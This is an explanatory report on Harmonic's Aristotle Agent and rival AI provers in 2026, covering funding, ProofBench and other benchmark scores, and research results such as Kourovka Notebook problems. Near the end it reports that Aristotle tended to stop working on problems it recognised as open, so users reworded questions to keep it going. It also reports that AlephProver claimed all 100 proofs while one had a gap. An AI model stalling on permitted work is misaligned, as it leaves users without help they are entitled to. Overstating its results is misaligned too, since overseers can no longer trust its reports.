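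Math Inc.'s Gauss works from proofs people have already found. After formalizing the prime number theorem in 2025, it produced about 200,000 lines of Lean verifying the solutions to the sphere-packing problem in 8 and 24 dimensions. It started from a detailed plan that people had prepared for dimension 8 and, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, from the original paper for dimension 24.

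Google's Aletheia looks for new proofs but writes them in English. According to The Batch's *Anthropic vs. the U.S. Government, Nano Banana’s Makeover, Frontier Agent Management*, one part of the system generates a solution, a second checks it, and a third revises it if the flaws look fixable; otherwise the first part starts again. Aletheia solved four open Erdős problems in the survey of 700, but people had to do a great deal of checking to find those four. Of 200 answers that mathematicians could clearly grade, 137 were wrong and only 13 were right under the intended reading of the problem.

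AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, is the most serious rival to Harmonic's claim. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* credits it with Lean proofs of three research results, including Fel's conjecture, an open problem in algebra. The paper says that AxiomProver started from statements in ordinary language and had "zero human guidance", which is very close to what Harmonic promised for Aristotle Agent.

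| System | Relevant result | Input | What people still did | Access in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Silver-medal score, July 2024 | Lean statements | Chose the problems and formalized them | Not open to the public |
| Gauss | Prime number theorem, September 2025 | A known proof, sometimes with a detailed plan | Supplied the proof and helped when it got stuck | Not open to the public |
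| Aletheia | Four Erdős problems, December 2025 | English | Chose the list of problems and graded the answers | Subscribers could use the underlying model, Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| AxiomProver | Fel's conjecture, early 2026 | English | Chose the problems and judged the results | Not open to the public |
| Leanstral | Release by Mistral, March 2026 | Lean projects | Set the task | Open source |
| Aristotle Agent | Launch, 17 March 2026 | English, LaTeX or a Lean project | Choose the problem, clarify it if necessary and judge the result | Open to the public, free |

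Harmonic's claim is strongest on access. Aristotle Agent was plausibly the first service open to everyone that took a research problem in English, managed a Lean project by itself and returned a checked proof. Even in June, Zhang and colleagues called Aristotle the only commercial Lean agent they could access. AxiomProver may have been as capable, but an outside mathematician could not sign up and give it a problem.

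The earlier prover already accepted English and was open to everyone, so only the project management was new. People willing to do the setup also had open alternatives. Numina-Lean-Agent combines Anthropic's Claude Code with tools for Lean, and two experts had used it to formalize a theorem in analysis in about 8,000 lines. In the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau project, one mathematician directed Gemini, Claude Code and Aristotle over ten days without writing any code. But both projects involved much more human guidance than Harmonic promised its agent would need.

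The claim is false if it means that Aristotle Agent was the first AI system to settle an open problem without a human proof idea, because Aletheia and AxiomProver had already done so. It is also false if it means the first to get from an English statement to a Lean proof without guidance, which AxiomProver had done on research problems. Aristotle Agent's users choose the problems, so it is not a mathematician if that means someone who decides which questions are worth asking.

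### Funding, sponsorships and price

Harmonic had raised $295 million by the time of the launch. Eco lists a $75 million round in September 2024, led by Sequoia Capital, and a $100 million round in July 2025, led by Kleiner Perkins. The July round valued Harmonic at $875 million. In November 2025 Harmonic raised another $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion, according to its *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence*. Ribbit Capital led that round, and Emerson Collective joined as a new investor. The valuation had risen by about two thirds in four months, before Harmonic began charging for Aristotle.

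The chipmaker Nvidia later joined the November round. Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* reported the investment in January 2026 but not its size. Harmonic then had fewer than 30 employees and planned to grow to between 50 and 75 and to spend much of the money on computing. Tenev told Axios that he expected most software and hardware to be "AI-generated and formally verified", which suggests that investors expected a much larger market than mathematics.

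Harmonic has also announced $1 million in sponsorships for mathematicians, in two forms. Principal Investigator Awards provide roughly $100,000 for an ambitious research project, along with early access to new Aristotle models. Rising Mathematician Awards are mainly for undergraduates who want to experiment with AI and formal mathematics and share what they learn. Harmonic does not say how many awards it will make, but the whole budget would cover about ten Principal Investigator Awards. The money may well lead to useful mathematics. It also means that some accounts of Aristotle will come from people Harmonic funds, so it is worth checking for a sponsorship before treating an account as independent.

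In January the company told Axios that it was not ready to say how or when it would charge for Aristotle. Tenev's "for now" in March left this open, and in June *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) still described Aristotle as a free service. In that project, Claude Code and Aristotle worked on the same gaps at the same time, and the project kept whichever proof arrived first. Of 89 jobs sent to Aristotle, 27 contributed to the final code, 45 returned results that the project did not use, and 17 were cancelled. Unused results cost users nothing while the service is free, but Harmonic still has to pay for the computing. As a rough guide to the scale, the model input and output for each of LeanMarathon's three long runs would together have cost between $189 and $624 at OpenAI's prices.

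## March to November 2026: Aristotle on ProofBench

Harmonic claimed at the launch that Aristotle ranked first on ProofBench. This is the easiest of its launch claims to check, because an outside company, Vals AI, runs the test and publishes the scores. The claim was probably true in March 2026, but by the end of October thirteen systems had scored higher than Aristotle, twelve of them general-purpose models.

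### How the benchmark works

ProofBench is Vals AI's name for FormalProofBench, the collection of vetted formal statements that Ravi and colleagues described in their March paper. Of the 200 problems, 56 are in real analysis, 34 in probability and 26 in functional analysis. The rest come from number theory, logic, algebra and algebraic geometry. The people who chose the problems looked for ones that went beyond Olympiad style and could be both stated and proved with the Mathlib available at the time.

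According to Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), the collection now has 100 public and 100 private problems. The leaderboard uses only the private ones, as Epoch AI notes. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen the exact Lean statements in training, but the mathematics itself is public because the problems come from textbooks and qualifying exams.

Vals AI's harness gives language models no internet access. In the March set-up, they had 40 turns, each with up to six tool calls, such as Mathlib searches and runs of Lean code. An accepted proof scores one point and anything else scores zero, including good work that a model never submits. Scores at the bottom of the board therefore reflect failure to submit in time as much as mathematical ability. DeepSeek V4, for example, proves nearly everything it submits but scores 16% because it usually runs out of turns before submitting.

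Vals AI runs `#print axioms` on every accepted proof, so a proof with a leftover `sorry` scores zero. It accepts `native_decide`, the compiled computation that Joseph Myers objected to in two of Aristotle's Olympiad proofs. An earlier version of the grader rejected it, but Vals AI decided that this enforced an unstated rule, since the instructions only forbade new axioms. The reversal changed seven models' scores by one problem each. A perfect score on ProofBench is therefore slightly weaker than 100 proofs from the standard axioms, though the difference hardly affects the ranking.

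### A sample problem

One published example is an exercise from Wheeden and Zygmund's textbook on measure theory. The task is to find a bounded continuous function f on the positive real numbers that tends to 0 at infinity, while the integral of |f|ᵖ is infinite for every p > 0. The function has to shrink so slowly that the integral stays infinite even when |f| is raised to a high power. For instance, 1/(x + 1) shrinks too fast, because the integral of its square is 1.

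With shorter names than in the original, the formal statement is:

```
open Set Filter MeasureTheory

theorem slow_decay : ∃ f : ℝ → ℝ,
    ContinuousOn f (Ioi 0) ∧
    (∃ M, ∀ x ∈ Ioi 0, |f x| ≤ M) ∧
    Tendsto f atTop (nhds 0) ∧
    ∀ p : ℝ, 0 < p →
      ¬ MemLp f (ENNReal.ofReal p) (volume.restrict (Ioi 0)) := by
  sorry
```

`Ioi 0` is the set of numbers greater than 0. The next three conditions are that f is continuous there, is bounded by some M, and tends to 0. The last is that f is not in Lᵖ, the space of functions for which |f|ᵖ has a finite integral. In Mathlib, `MemLp` also requires f to be measurable, so a function could meet the last condition just by not being measurable. The continuity condition rules this out, but reviewers of a formal statement have to check for such cases.

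The model's proof uses f(x) = 1/log(x + 2). It relies on the fact that the logarithm grows more slowly than any power: log y ≤ yᵉ/e for every positive y and every exponent e > 0 (here e is just a small number, not the base of the logarithm). Setting y = x + 2 and e = 1/(2p), then raising both sides to the power p, gives

```
(log(x + 2))^p ≤ (2p)^p · √(x + 2) ≤ (2p)^p · x     for x ≥ 2
```

The second inequality holds because x + 2 ≤ x² in that range. Taking reciprocals shows that f(x)ᵖ is at least a positive constant times 1/x. The integral of 1/x from 2 to infinity is infinite, so the integral of f(x)ᵖ is too. This argument takes a few lines on paper, but the Lean proof takes 66, many of them for side conditions that Mathlib's lemmas about reciprocals and inequalities require, such as log(x + 2) being positive.

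In early 2026, models often passed or failed on this kind of detail. Ravi and colleagues print two attempts at a problem from Amir Dembo's probability notes, which asks for a proof that a certain measure is countably additive (the size of an infinite union of disjoint sets is the sum of their sizes). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both separated the first n sets from the rest and argued that the size of the rest tends to 0. Claude's proof passed, but Gemini's failed because it applied lemmas about real numbers to nonnegative reals, which Lean stores as a different type. On another problem, Claude had the right strategy but failed on a similar technicality, while GPT-5.2 succeeded. A low score at that time therefore did not necessarily mean that a model lacked the mathematical idea.

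### The lead at the launch

The March paper is the best baseline for the launch claim. It tested 13 general-purpose models on all 200 problems and did not include Aristotle. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 33.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro was second with 18.5%. Claude averaged 67 minutes and $1.34 per problem.

Harmonic said at the launch that Aristotle beat its closest competitor "by 15%", according to the news report *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev Touts Autonomous Mathematician As Harmonic Unveils Aristotle Agent*, which gives neither score. The scores were apparently 71% and 56%, which would make the lead 15 percentage points, as Eco's guide says, or about 27% in relative terms. No surviving scoreboard from that week confirms either score. The runner-up was probably GPT-5.4, since Vals AI's *GPT 5.4 (xhigh)* (2026) says the company ran that model through its full set of benchmarks on 5 March, twelve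 days before the launch. That would also explain how the best general-purpose score could be so far above the paper's 33.5%, which came from older models.

On 9 June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 77%, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Aristotle's score at that point was therefore no higher than 77%, which is consistent with 71%. Harmonic had held the lead for at most twelve weeks.

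### The board in October and November

On 29 October 2026 Aristotle was in 14th place with 86%. In November the same score put it 15th. Selected rows from the October board:

| Rank | System | Score | Average cost per problem | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 | 5m 48s |
| 1 (tied) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 | 5m 51s |
| 1 (tied) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 | 7m 58s |
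| 1 (tied) | AlephProver | 100% | $9.35 | 18m 28s |
| 5 (tied) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | $0.23 | 4m 45s |
| 5 (tied) | GPT-6 Astra | 99% | $1.71 | 5m 08s |
| 5 (tied) | Gemini 4 Argon | 99% | $0.78 | 6m 20s |
| 5 (tied) | Claude Opus 5 | 99% | $1.79 | 9m 51s |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5 | 95% | $5.23 | 13m 43s |
| 12 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | $0.17 | 6m 58s |
| 13 | Kimi K3 | 87% | $1.65 | 34m 31s |
| 14 | Aristotle | 86% | not recorded | not recorded |

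AlephProver, from the company Logical Intelligence, is the only other system on the board built specifically for formal proofs.

Aristotle's exact rank means little. With 100 problems, a score of 86% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so Aristotle is not clearly different from Haiku 5.5 and Kimi K3 above it or from several models just below. But three models proved all 100 theorems, and Aristotle missed 14, which is too many to explain by chance. Eight systems scored 99% or 100%, so ProofBench can barely separate the leaders or measure their further progress.

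These scores come from version 1.1 of the benchmark, and Vals AI warns against comparing them with results from earlier versions. Claude Fable 5 had 77% in June and has 95% now, although it is the same model. Accepting `native_decide` can account for only one of those 18 points, and Vals AI does not list the other changes. Some or all of Aristotle's rise from an apparent 71% in March to 86% in October may therefore come from the new benchmark version rather than from improvements by Harmonic. The rise of the best general-purpose score from 33.5% to 100% is also an inexact measure of progress, but most of the gain is surely real, since newer Claude models also finish in about six minutes where Opus 4.5 took over an hour.

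Vals AI does not date Aristotle's run either. If Harmonic has improved the system since then, the listed score is lower than what users would now get. This applies to any model updated since its test, but most of those are listed again under a new name, while Aristotle has only one entry.

### How Aristotle's test differed

Vals AI tested Aristotle slightly differently from the language models. It sent Aristotle a Lean file with the proof left as `sorry` and an instruction modelled on the one the language models received, and the rest of the run took place on Harmonic's own servers. Epoch AI, which republishes the ProofBench scores, keeps Aristotle's result in its data but leaves it off the chart.

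| | Language models | Aristotle | AlephProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Vals AI's | Harmonic's | Logical Intelligence's |
| Internet | None | Web search, with no way to turn it off | Turned off |
| What it returns | One proof | A whole file, with extra lemmas if needed | A proof, with extra lemmas if needed |
| Lean version | 4.25.2 | 4.28 | 4.25.2 |
| Limit per problem | 40 turns | Not stated | $500 and 24 hours |

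Vals AI used the newer Lean version so that Aristotle would not lose points because of library changes. That version came with a newer Mathlib, which may contain useful theorems that the other systems had to prove themselves. It is unknown whether this helped Aristotle on any of the 100 problems.

Aristotle can state extra lemmas separately and build on them, whereas a language model has to put every intermediate result inside a single proof, as the example above does with a small fact about reciprocals. Vals AI regards this as a difference in what the systems are allowed to write rather than in the mathematics. That seems right, though separate lemmas become more convenient as proofs get longer.

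The missing cost matters more. Aristotle is free to users, so Vals AI had no cost to record, and it did not record the running time either. The twelve language models ahead of Aristotle cost an average of between $0.17 and $5.23 per problem. Without a figure for Aristotle, we can't tell whether Harmonic used more or less computing than those models did. The scores therefore don't show whether a specialized search can compete with general-purpose models on equal computing, a question Kripner and Straka left open.

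Ravi and colleagues found in March that models which ran Lean code more often tended to do better. That pattern is gone from the October leaderboard. According to Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 make far fewer tool calls than most models, because they look up a particular lemma, confirm it in Lean and submit. The 2025 version of Aristotle, by contrast, ran Lean at every step of a large search. Strong general-purpose models now seem to need much less feedback from Lean for problems at this level.

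Vals AI ran every other system once, at settings the system's owner supplied, but AlephProver had the advantage of a second run. Its first run used limits of $75 and 90 minutes per problem, taken from scripts that Logical Intelligence had supplied, and scored 99%. The service reported that it had proved all 100 problems, but one of its proofs had a gap. Logical Intelligence then said the limits were lower than intended and asked for another run with higher ones, which scored 100%.

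### Web search on 60 problems

Vals AI verified that Aristotle searched the web on 60 of the 100 problems. Aristotle solved all 40 problems on which it did not search. Since it solved 86 in total, it must have solved 46 of the 60 on which it searched, or 77%.

These numbers don't show how much searching helped or hurt. Aristotle probably searches when it is stuck, in which case the 60 problems where it searched were harder to begin with. To measure the effect, Vals AI would have to run the same problems with search turned off, and Harmonic's API has no setting for that. If the 40 successes without search are repeatable, Aristotle can solve at least 40% of the problems without the web. Its score under the same conditions as the language models could be anywhere from 40% to 86%, and perhaps closer to 86% if most of the searches were for minor things.

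What Aristotle found also matters, but Vals AI does not report it. A search for the name of a Mathlib theorem would be harmless, since the language models had a tool for that. But worked answers to exercises in well-known textbooks are often online, and a system that finds one doesn't have to think of the argument, only turn it into Lean. An existing Lean proof of the same theorem would help even more. The private split keeps Vals AI's own formal statements off the web, but it can't keep the theorems themselves off it.

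The language models may have seen the same solutions during training, so their scores don't prove originality. But neither they nor AlephProver could look anything up during the test. Aristotle had the advantage of web access and still finished behind AlephProver and twelve of the language models. A working mathematician who wants a finished proof benefits from an agent that searches the literature. The search is a problem only if readers treat the 86% as a measure of how well Aristotle reasons unaided.

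### The Hartshorne problem

The most impressive of the Aristotle proofs that Vals AI describes is of a result in Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. An affine variety is, roughly, a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape defined by polynomial equations that does not break up into smaller shapes of the same kind. A hypersurface is the set of solutions to a single polynomial equation. Aristotle proved that if a hypersurface does not contain an affine variety, then every piece of their intersection has dimension one lower than the variety.

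For example, the equation z = xy defines a surface in three-dimensional space, with dimension 2. The plane z = 0 cuts it where xy = 0, which is two lines, x = 0 and y = 0. Both have dimension 1, as the theorem predicts. What it rules out is an intersection with a stray piece of the wrong dimension, such as a line and a separate point. (This needs complex numbers or something like them. Over the real numbers, x² + y² = 0 cuts the plane in a single point, and the dimension falls by two.)

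The picture is simple, but the proof needs a theory of dimension in algebra. Algebraists measure the dimension of a ring by its longest chain of prime ideals, which corresponds to a chain of shapes inside one another: a point on a curve on a surface. Aristotle wrote about 450 lines of supporting theory before proving the theorem itself. Vals AI lists the main ingredients, all of them standard:

- Noether normalization relates any affine variety to ordinary space of the same dimension, by way of a polynomial ring.
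- The going-up and going-down theorems carry chains of prime ideals between that polynomial ring and the ring of the variety, so that their lengths can be compared.
- A calculation for polynomial rings gives the dimension at a point of ordinary space.
- Krull's principal ideal theorem, in a version for these rings, says that one additional equation can lower the dimension by at most one.

This mathematics is decades old and in many textbooks, so Aristotle did not have to discover any of it. It did have to work out which parts were necessary, state them in Lean in compatible forms, and prove them all. Returning a whole file is most useful for this kind of work, which is closer to building a small library than to filling a gap. Vals AI does not say whether this was one of the 60 problems on which Aristotle searched the web.

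Vals AI's page still calls the Hartshorne problem one that Aristotle proved "and no language model did". That must have been written before the latest results, because three Claude models have now proved all 100 problems in the private set, which includes this one. It was also the one AlephProver missed in its first run. AlephProver failed three more times when Vals AI retried the problem at the original limits, then proved it with higher limits in 69 minutes for $113. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proved the entire set for about $56.

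## April to October 2026: results on other benchmarks

On ProofBench, each system gets a formal statement and only has to prove it. Two other outside tests from 2026 work the same way. Aristotle finished far ahead of general-purpose models on one and was third on the other in June. A third test starts from English instead of a formal statement, and Aristotle did worse on it than ordinary coding agents.

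Yang's *Formal-AVS* tested seven systems on theorems from one area of statistics. Lean's developers run lean-eval, a public leaderboard for proofs of hard theorems. Jana, Ganesh and colleagues built LoCoBench, which produced the scores given earlier for Claude Code, Codex and the AIProver tool.

| Test | Input | Aristotle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal-AVS | Lean statements | 53 of 60 | 22 of 60 for the best general-purpose model in one attempt |
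| lean-eval, 1 June | Lean statements | 38 solved | 45 for ByteDance's Seed Prover |
| LoCoBench, October | Theorems and proofs in English | 18.4% | 41.9% for Claude Code, 79.8% with AIProver |

### Formal-AVS: statistics under continuous monitoring

A company that compares two versions of a web page may check the results every day and stop as soon as one version looks better. An ordinary 95% confidence interval does not account for these repeated checks. It misses the true value 5% of the time on any single check, but each further check adds another chance to miss. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one miss is about 14%.

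A confidence sequence solves the problem with a stronger guarantee. Write θ for the true value and Cₙ for the interval after n observations:

```
ordinary interval:      for every n,  P(θ is in Cₙ) ≥ 95%
confidence sequence:    P(for every n, θ is in Cₙ) ≥ 95%
```

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a candidate value for the average. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The sequence therefore excludes any candidate against which the gambler reaches $20.

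Yang's 60 theorems cover four families of these methods, including betting. The proofs use a companion library and a fixed version of Mathlib. The work has a practical purpose, since a small bug in the code for such a method can invalidate its guarantee without any visible sign.

General-purpose models with a single attempt proved none of the "cross-function" theorems, which connect several functions in the library. Only Aristotle had proved any until Yang let another model revise its work over four rounds, and that model proved one.

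Yang calls Aristotle's 53 proofs "axiom-clean", which normally means that they use only Lean's three standard axioms, without `sorry` or `native_decide`. ProofBench accepts proofs that use `native_decide`.

Aristotle also exposed errors in the benchmark. Three of the 60 statements were false as written, and every other system had accepted them, though none can have proved them, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the proofs. Such errors are easy to make. For example, a common formula for the half-width of an interval after n observations is √(log(2/α)/(2n)), where α is the allowed error rate. A hypothetical benchmark statement might claim that this is positive for every natural number n. A prover can disprove that by trying n = 0, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and defines division by zero as 0, which makes the half-width 0.

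Aristotle's search for disproofs had already exposed the false exercises in Tao's textbook. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* reports the same benefit on a larger scale. Of 220 submissions, Aristotle proved 111 and disproved 28. Some of the false statements omitted a measurability hypothesis, and others gave a decay rate that fails for the Coulomb force. The paper calls the disproofs arguably more valuable than the proofs because they exposed mistakes before other work depended on them.

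If Yang left the three false statements in the set, no system could have scored above 57, and Aristotle missed at most four theorems that had a proof. However, the gap between 53 and 22 is larger than Aristotle's real advantage, because Yang's record of the Aristotle work covers 14 sessions, while the general-purpose models behind the 22 had one attempt per theorem. The four-round loop is a fairer comparison, but still not an equal one. The theorems also come from a single narrow subject, so the score may not carry over to others.

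### How lean-eval works

Lean's developers created the lean-eval repository on 10 April 2026. Anyone can propose a problem for review. Problems should be hard but usually not open, and preferably have a public proof in ordinary mathematics. Stating a problem should require only Mathlib's existing definitions and about a page of new ones.

Anyone can also submit a solution. According to Lean's instructions, the only requirement is that it be accepted by comparator, the tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement. Participants can use as much time, computing and human help as they like, and the code doesn't have to be readable.

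Aristotle has an unusual disadvantage on this benchmark. The maintainer explains on Lean's site that if a single query to Aristotle solved a candidate problem, the problem was typically "too easy" and was left out. Suppose Aristotle and an equally good prover can each solve 60 of 100 candidates in one query, with 45 in common. If the maintainer drops the 60 that Aristotle solves, 40 problems remain. With one query per problem, Aristotle solves none of them and the other prover solves 15.

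Aristotle's solutions on the board must therefore come mostly from longer or repeated runs, later versions, or problems that nobody screened in this way. The size of the effect is unknown, but it makes a small deficit on this board poor evidence that Aristotle is the weaker prover.

### From second place to the autumn leaders

The earliest standings come from a competitor. On 14 May, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) gave its own AlephProver 31 of 60 problems, Aristotle 27, and Claude Opus 4.7 with human guidance 19. (The post also puts AlephProver ahead on two software tests, VeriSoftBench and VERINA. Aristotle's 96.8% on VERINA comes from Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*.)

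Lean's own board for 1 June has the same two systems in the same order, with AlephProver at 43 theorems and Aristotle at 38, but both were behind Seed Prover, which had entered on 20 May and had 45. AlephProver had solved every theorem that Aristotle had, plus five more, and Seed Prover had solved every theorem that AlephProver had, plus two more. The board records only successes, so it doesn't show whether anyone tried Aristotle on the theorems it hadn't solved.

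The totals also count some work more than once. Aristotle proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies, possibly random, from which no player gains by switching alone. An intermediate result in that proof supplied most of a proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself maps some point to itself. The Brouwer proof counts as a separate entry and also supplied part of the entries for two related theorems by Schauder and Kakutani. Four of Aristotle's 38 solutions therefore share much of their content. AlephProver's entries for the same four theorems also overlap.

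The systems also received different human help. After AlephProver first failed to prove Brouwer's theorem, its operators told it to follow a proof by John Milnor and to avoid several topics that Mathlib covers too thinly. They therefore supplied the proof idea, one of the five human steps. The notes on Aristotle's entry mention prompting by a person but no such hint. According to most of Aristotle's notes, comparator alone checked the proofs, and nobody reviewed or supervised them.

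The earlier problem with Lean versions persisted in a milder form. Aristotle wrote for Lean 4.28, while the benchmark used a preliminary release of 4.30. Kim Morrison submitted several of its proofs anyway and used comparator to check them. Someone had to manually update the proof of Sturm's theorem, which is about counting the real roots of a polynomial.

On Lean's later board, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover leads with 264 solutions, all submitted between 29 August and 15 October, and a team called Humanfia is second with 262. These totals are not directly comparable with Aristotle's 38 in June because the problem set had grown a great deal, but the theorems had also become harder. For example, both leaders proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction and which mathematicians had settled only in 2025.

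Humanfia's software splits a theorem into smaller statements, which general-purpose models, rather than a specialized prover, prove in parallel. The entry is labeled "Humanifa + GPT 5.6 sol", although the team used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for the Kakeya proof. According to Lean's documentation, participants type in their own labels, so a name on this board does not reliably identify a model.

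### LoCoBench: does the translation keep its meaning?

In LoCoBench, a system receives a theorem and its proof in English and has to write both in Lean. Of the 771 items, 700 come from the library of Mizar, an older proof language, and 71 from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. Jana and colleagues picked the Mizar theorems with the longest proofs, 100 in each of seven fields, and used Claude Code to translate them into English. None had a public Lean version that a system could copy.

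A system gets four attempts at each item and needs one success. Lean checks that the file compiles and that the proof is complete. Two language models then judge the meaning. Each compares the Lean statement with the original formal statement, and also compares an English translation of the Lean with the English input. All four comparisons must pass.

| System | Compiles | Right meaning, complete proof |
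|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 93.3% | 14.8% |
| Aristotle | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without tools | 63.7% | 25.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 and AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

Compiling is a poor measure of success, as the first row shows. Claude Code with the older Opus 4.7 nearly always produced code that Lean accepted, but the code was rarely a complete proof of the right theorem.

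Aristotle's deficit, by contrast, comes mostly from files that did not compile. On the items where at least one of its files compiled, it got the meaning right about 43% of the time, close to the 45% for Claude Code with Opus 5, though those items may have been easier, which would inflate Aristotle's figure. When the meaning was right, the proof was almost always complete. The compilation failures are odd for a system that checks its work in Lean. Possible causes include a mismatch between Lean versions and definitions missing from Mathlib.

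AIProver combines an open-weight model with a harness that gives it Lean tools. Its training rewards stating the right theorem more than finishing the proof. A complete proof of the wrong theorem earns 0.30 out of 1, an unfinished proof of the right theorem earns 0.50, and a complete proof of the right theorem earns at least 0.90. To check whether a statement is right, the training program tries to prove in Lean that the statement and a trusted version imply each other. If only one direction works, the statement is too weak or too strong and gets partial credit. Separately, a coding agent repeatedly rewrites the harness, using a record of which earlier changes helped.

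AIProver's scores need some caution because its developers built the benchmark and trained the tool on other theorems from the same Mizar library. Neither fact affects the comparison between Aristotle and plain Claude Code or Codex. Claude models may have benefited from English that another Claude model wrote, but this can't explain why Codex also beat Aristotle. The judges can make mistakes, and they assess only the statement. The test does not check whether the Lean proof follows the English one, because Jana and colleagues consider no existing check reliable enough.

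### Why the results differ

Aristotle's results depend most on the kind of task. It does best when a person has already written the formal statement, and LoCoBench is the only one of these tests that requires the system to write it. Aristotle had the same weakness with formal statements on the Pólya–Szegő problems in March. Longer tasks are also harder. Aristotle completed neither of the research papers that Zhang and colleagues gave it, and their own system needed 8,513 and 3,988 lines of Lean to finish them.

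The number of attempts also differs. Yang's work with Aristotle spanned 14 sessions, and lean-eval participants can try as often as they like. LoCoBench allows only four attempts per item. Someone who kept correcting Aristotle's statements would probably score much higher than 18.4%.

The results also depend on which rival models a test includes. On LoCoBench, Aristotle beats Claude Code with Opus 4.7 but loses to Claude Code with Opus 5 by more than 20 points. Yang's best single-attempt score of 22 likewise applies only to the models tested at the time. Since general-purpose models reached 100% on ProofBench by October, newer ones would probably do much better on Formal-AVS too.

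## March to October 2026: mathematics done with Aristotle after the launch

In a few papers from 2026, Aristotle found new proofs. In others, it formalized arguments by people or other AI models, or proved individual lemmas for a larger project. Unlike in benchmark tests, where the problems are already chosen, mathematicians who used Aristotle in their own research had to find questions that suited it and judge the value of its answers.

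### Stamps with negative values

The postage stamp problem is to choose two stamp values so that an envelope with room for h stamps can carry every amount up to the highest possible limit. With values 1 and 3 and room for three stamps, the envelope can carry every amount up to 7, but not 8. Mathematicians write these values as the set {0, 1, 3}, where 0 stands for an empty space. Sums of exactly three members, with repeats allowed, cover every whole number from 0 to 7, so the set is a 3-basis for 7. In 1955 Alfred Stöhr proved that the highest possible limit for two values is (h² + 6h + 1)/4, rounded down.

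In 2026 the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson asked what changes if at least one of the three numbers must be negative. With three terms, the set {−1, 1, 2} makes every integer from 0 = 2 − 1 − 1 to 6 = 2 + 2 + 2, but not 7. Aristotle found the general pattern, which van Doorn, Monticone and Nathanson report in *Positivity and Negativity for h-Bases for n* (2026). Requiring a negative number never raises the limit. It lowers the limit when h, the number of terms, is odd or equal to 4, and makes no difference for any other even h.

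| Terms (h) | Best limit without negatives | Best limit with a negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 14 | below 14 |
| 6 | 18 | 18 |

The published argument for odd h is short. Call the numbers a < b < c, and write x = b − a and y = c − a. If the sums cover everything from 0 to N, and N is larger than h, then

```
N ≤ (h² + 6h + 1)/4 − (y − (h + 3)/2)²
```

A set reaches Stöhr's limit only if the squared term is zero, so y = (h + 3)/2. The other inequalities in the proof must then also be equalities, and h must divide x − 1. If a is negative, x − 1 lies between 1 and (h − 1)/2, so h can't divide it. If a = 0, then x = 1, and the result is Stöhr's set {0, 1, (h + 3)/2}.

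Wouter van Doorn and Pietro Monticone, who works at Harmonic, used Aristotle to get the first proofs, complete with Lean verification. Nathanson studied those proofs, questioned Aristotle about them through its chat interface, and wrote new ones that keep some of its methods. No human supplied the original idea, so judged on the third human step, this is a discovery by Aristotle. It is a modest discovery, because the question was only months old, so few people can have tried it, and the exact limit with a negative number is still unknown for most odd h.

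### Eight problems from the Kourovka Notebook

The group theory results cited earlier for a definition of "autonomous" are more substantial. Aristotle solved eight open problems from the Kourovka Notebook, which group theorists have compiled since 1965. One of the eight dates from 1969. The editors received the first two solutions within a week of the March launch and later described them as the first in the Notebook's history to come from an AI system.

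Problem 18.50, for example, is about multiplying elements of a group in different orders. The order can change the product, so n elements can have up to n! different products, one for each order. Stefan Kohl asked in 2013 whether, for every k from 1 to n!, some group contains n elements with exactly k different products.

Aristotle's construction uses a group in which rearranging the factors multiplies the product by a power of a fixed element z, which commutes with every element. The construction can give each of the n! orders of n elements a different exponent, from 0 to n! − 1. With three elements, the exponents run from 0 to 5. If z⁴ = 1, exponents 4 and 5 have the same effect as 0 and 1, which leaves exactly four products. Setting zᵏ = 1 likewise leaves exactly k products, for any k up to n!.

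van Doorn and colleagues chose the problems with Aristotle's abilities in mind. They avoided famous ones, favoured questions that an example or counterexample might settle, and preferred subjects whose basic concepts were already in Mathlib. They do not report how many problems they tried, so eight solutions can't be turned into a success rate.

Aristotle usually wrote correct formal statements that needed little editing. It made mistakes mainly when a concept had several definitions in the literature and it chose the wrong one or mixed them.

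The team had more trouble getting Aristotle to keep going, because it tended to stop working on problems it recognized as open. They asked it for an outline first, turned hard steps into separate lemmas, or reworded a question so that it no longer looked like a known open problem. Aristotle quickly reduced Problem 21.8, which is about a group of permutations of the integers, to a question about finite permutations. The team then isolated the remaining part, which Aristotle attempted more readily.

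The authors say they gave no guidance about which mathematical steps to take. This slightly overstates Aristotle's independence, since choosing which piece to isolate is a mathematical judgement, even if Aristotle found the piece. Because the authors made that choice, the results also do not show Aristotle solving research problems in one unattended run.

The people who had posed the problems were essential for the fifth step, judging the result:

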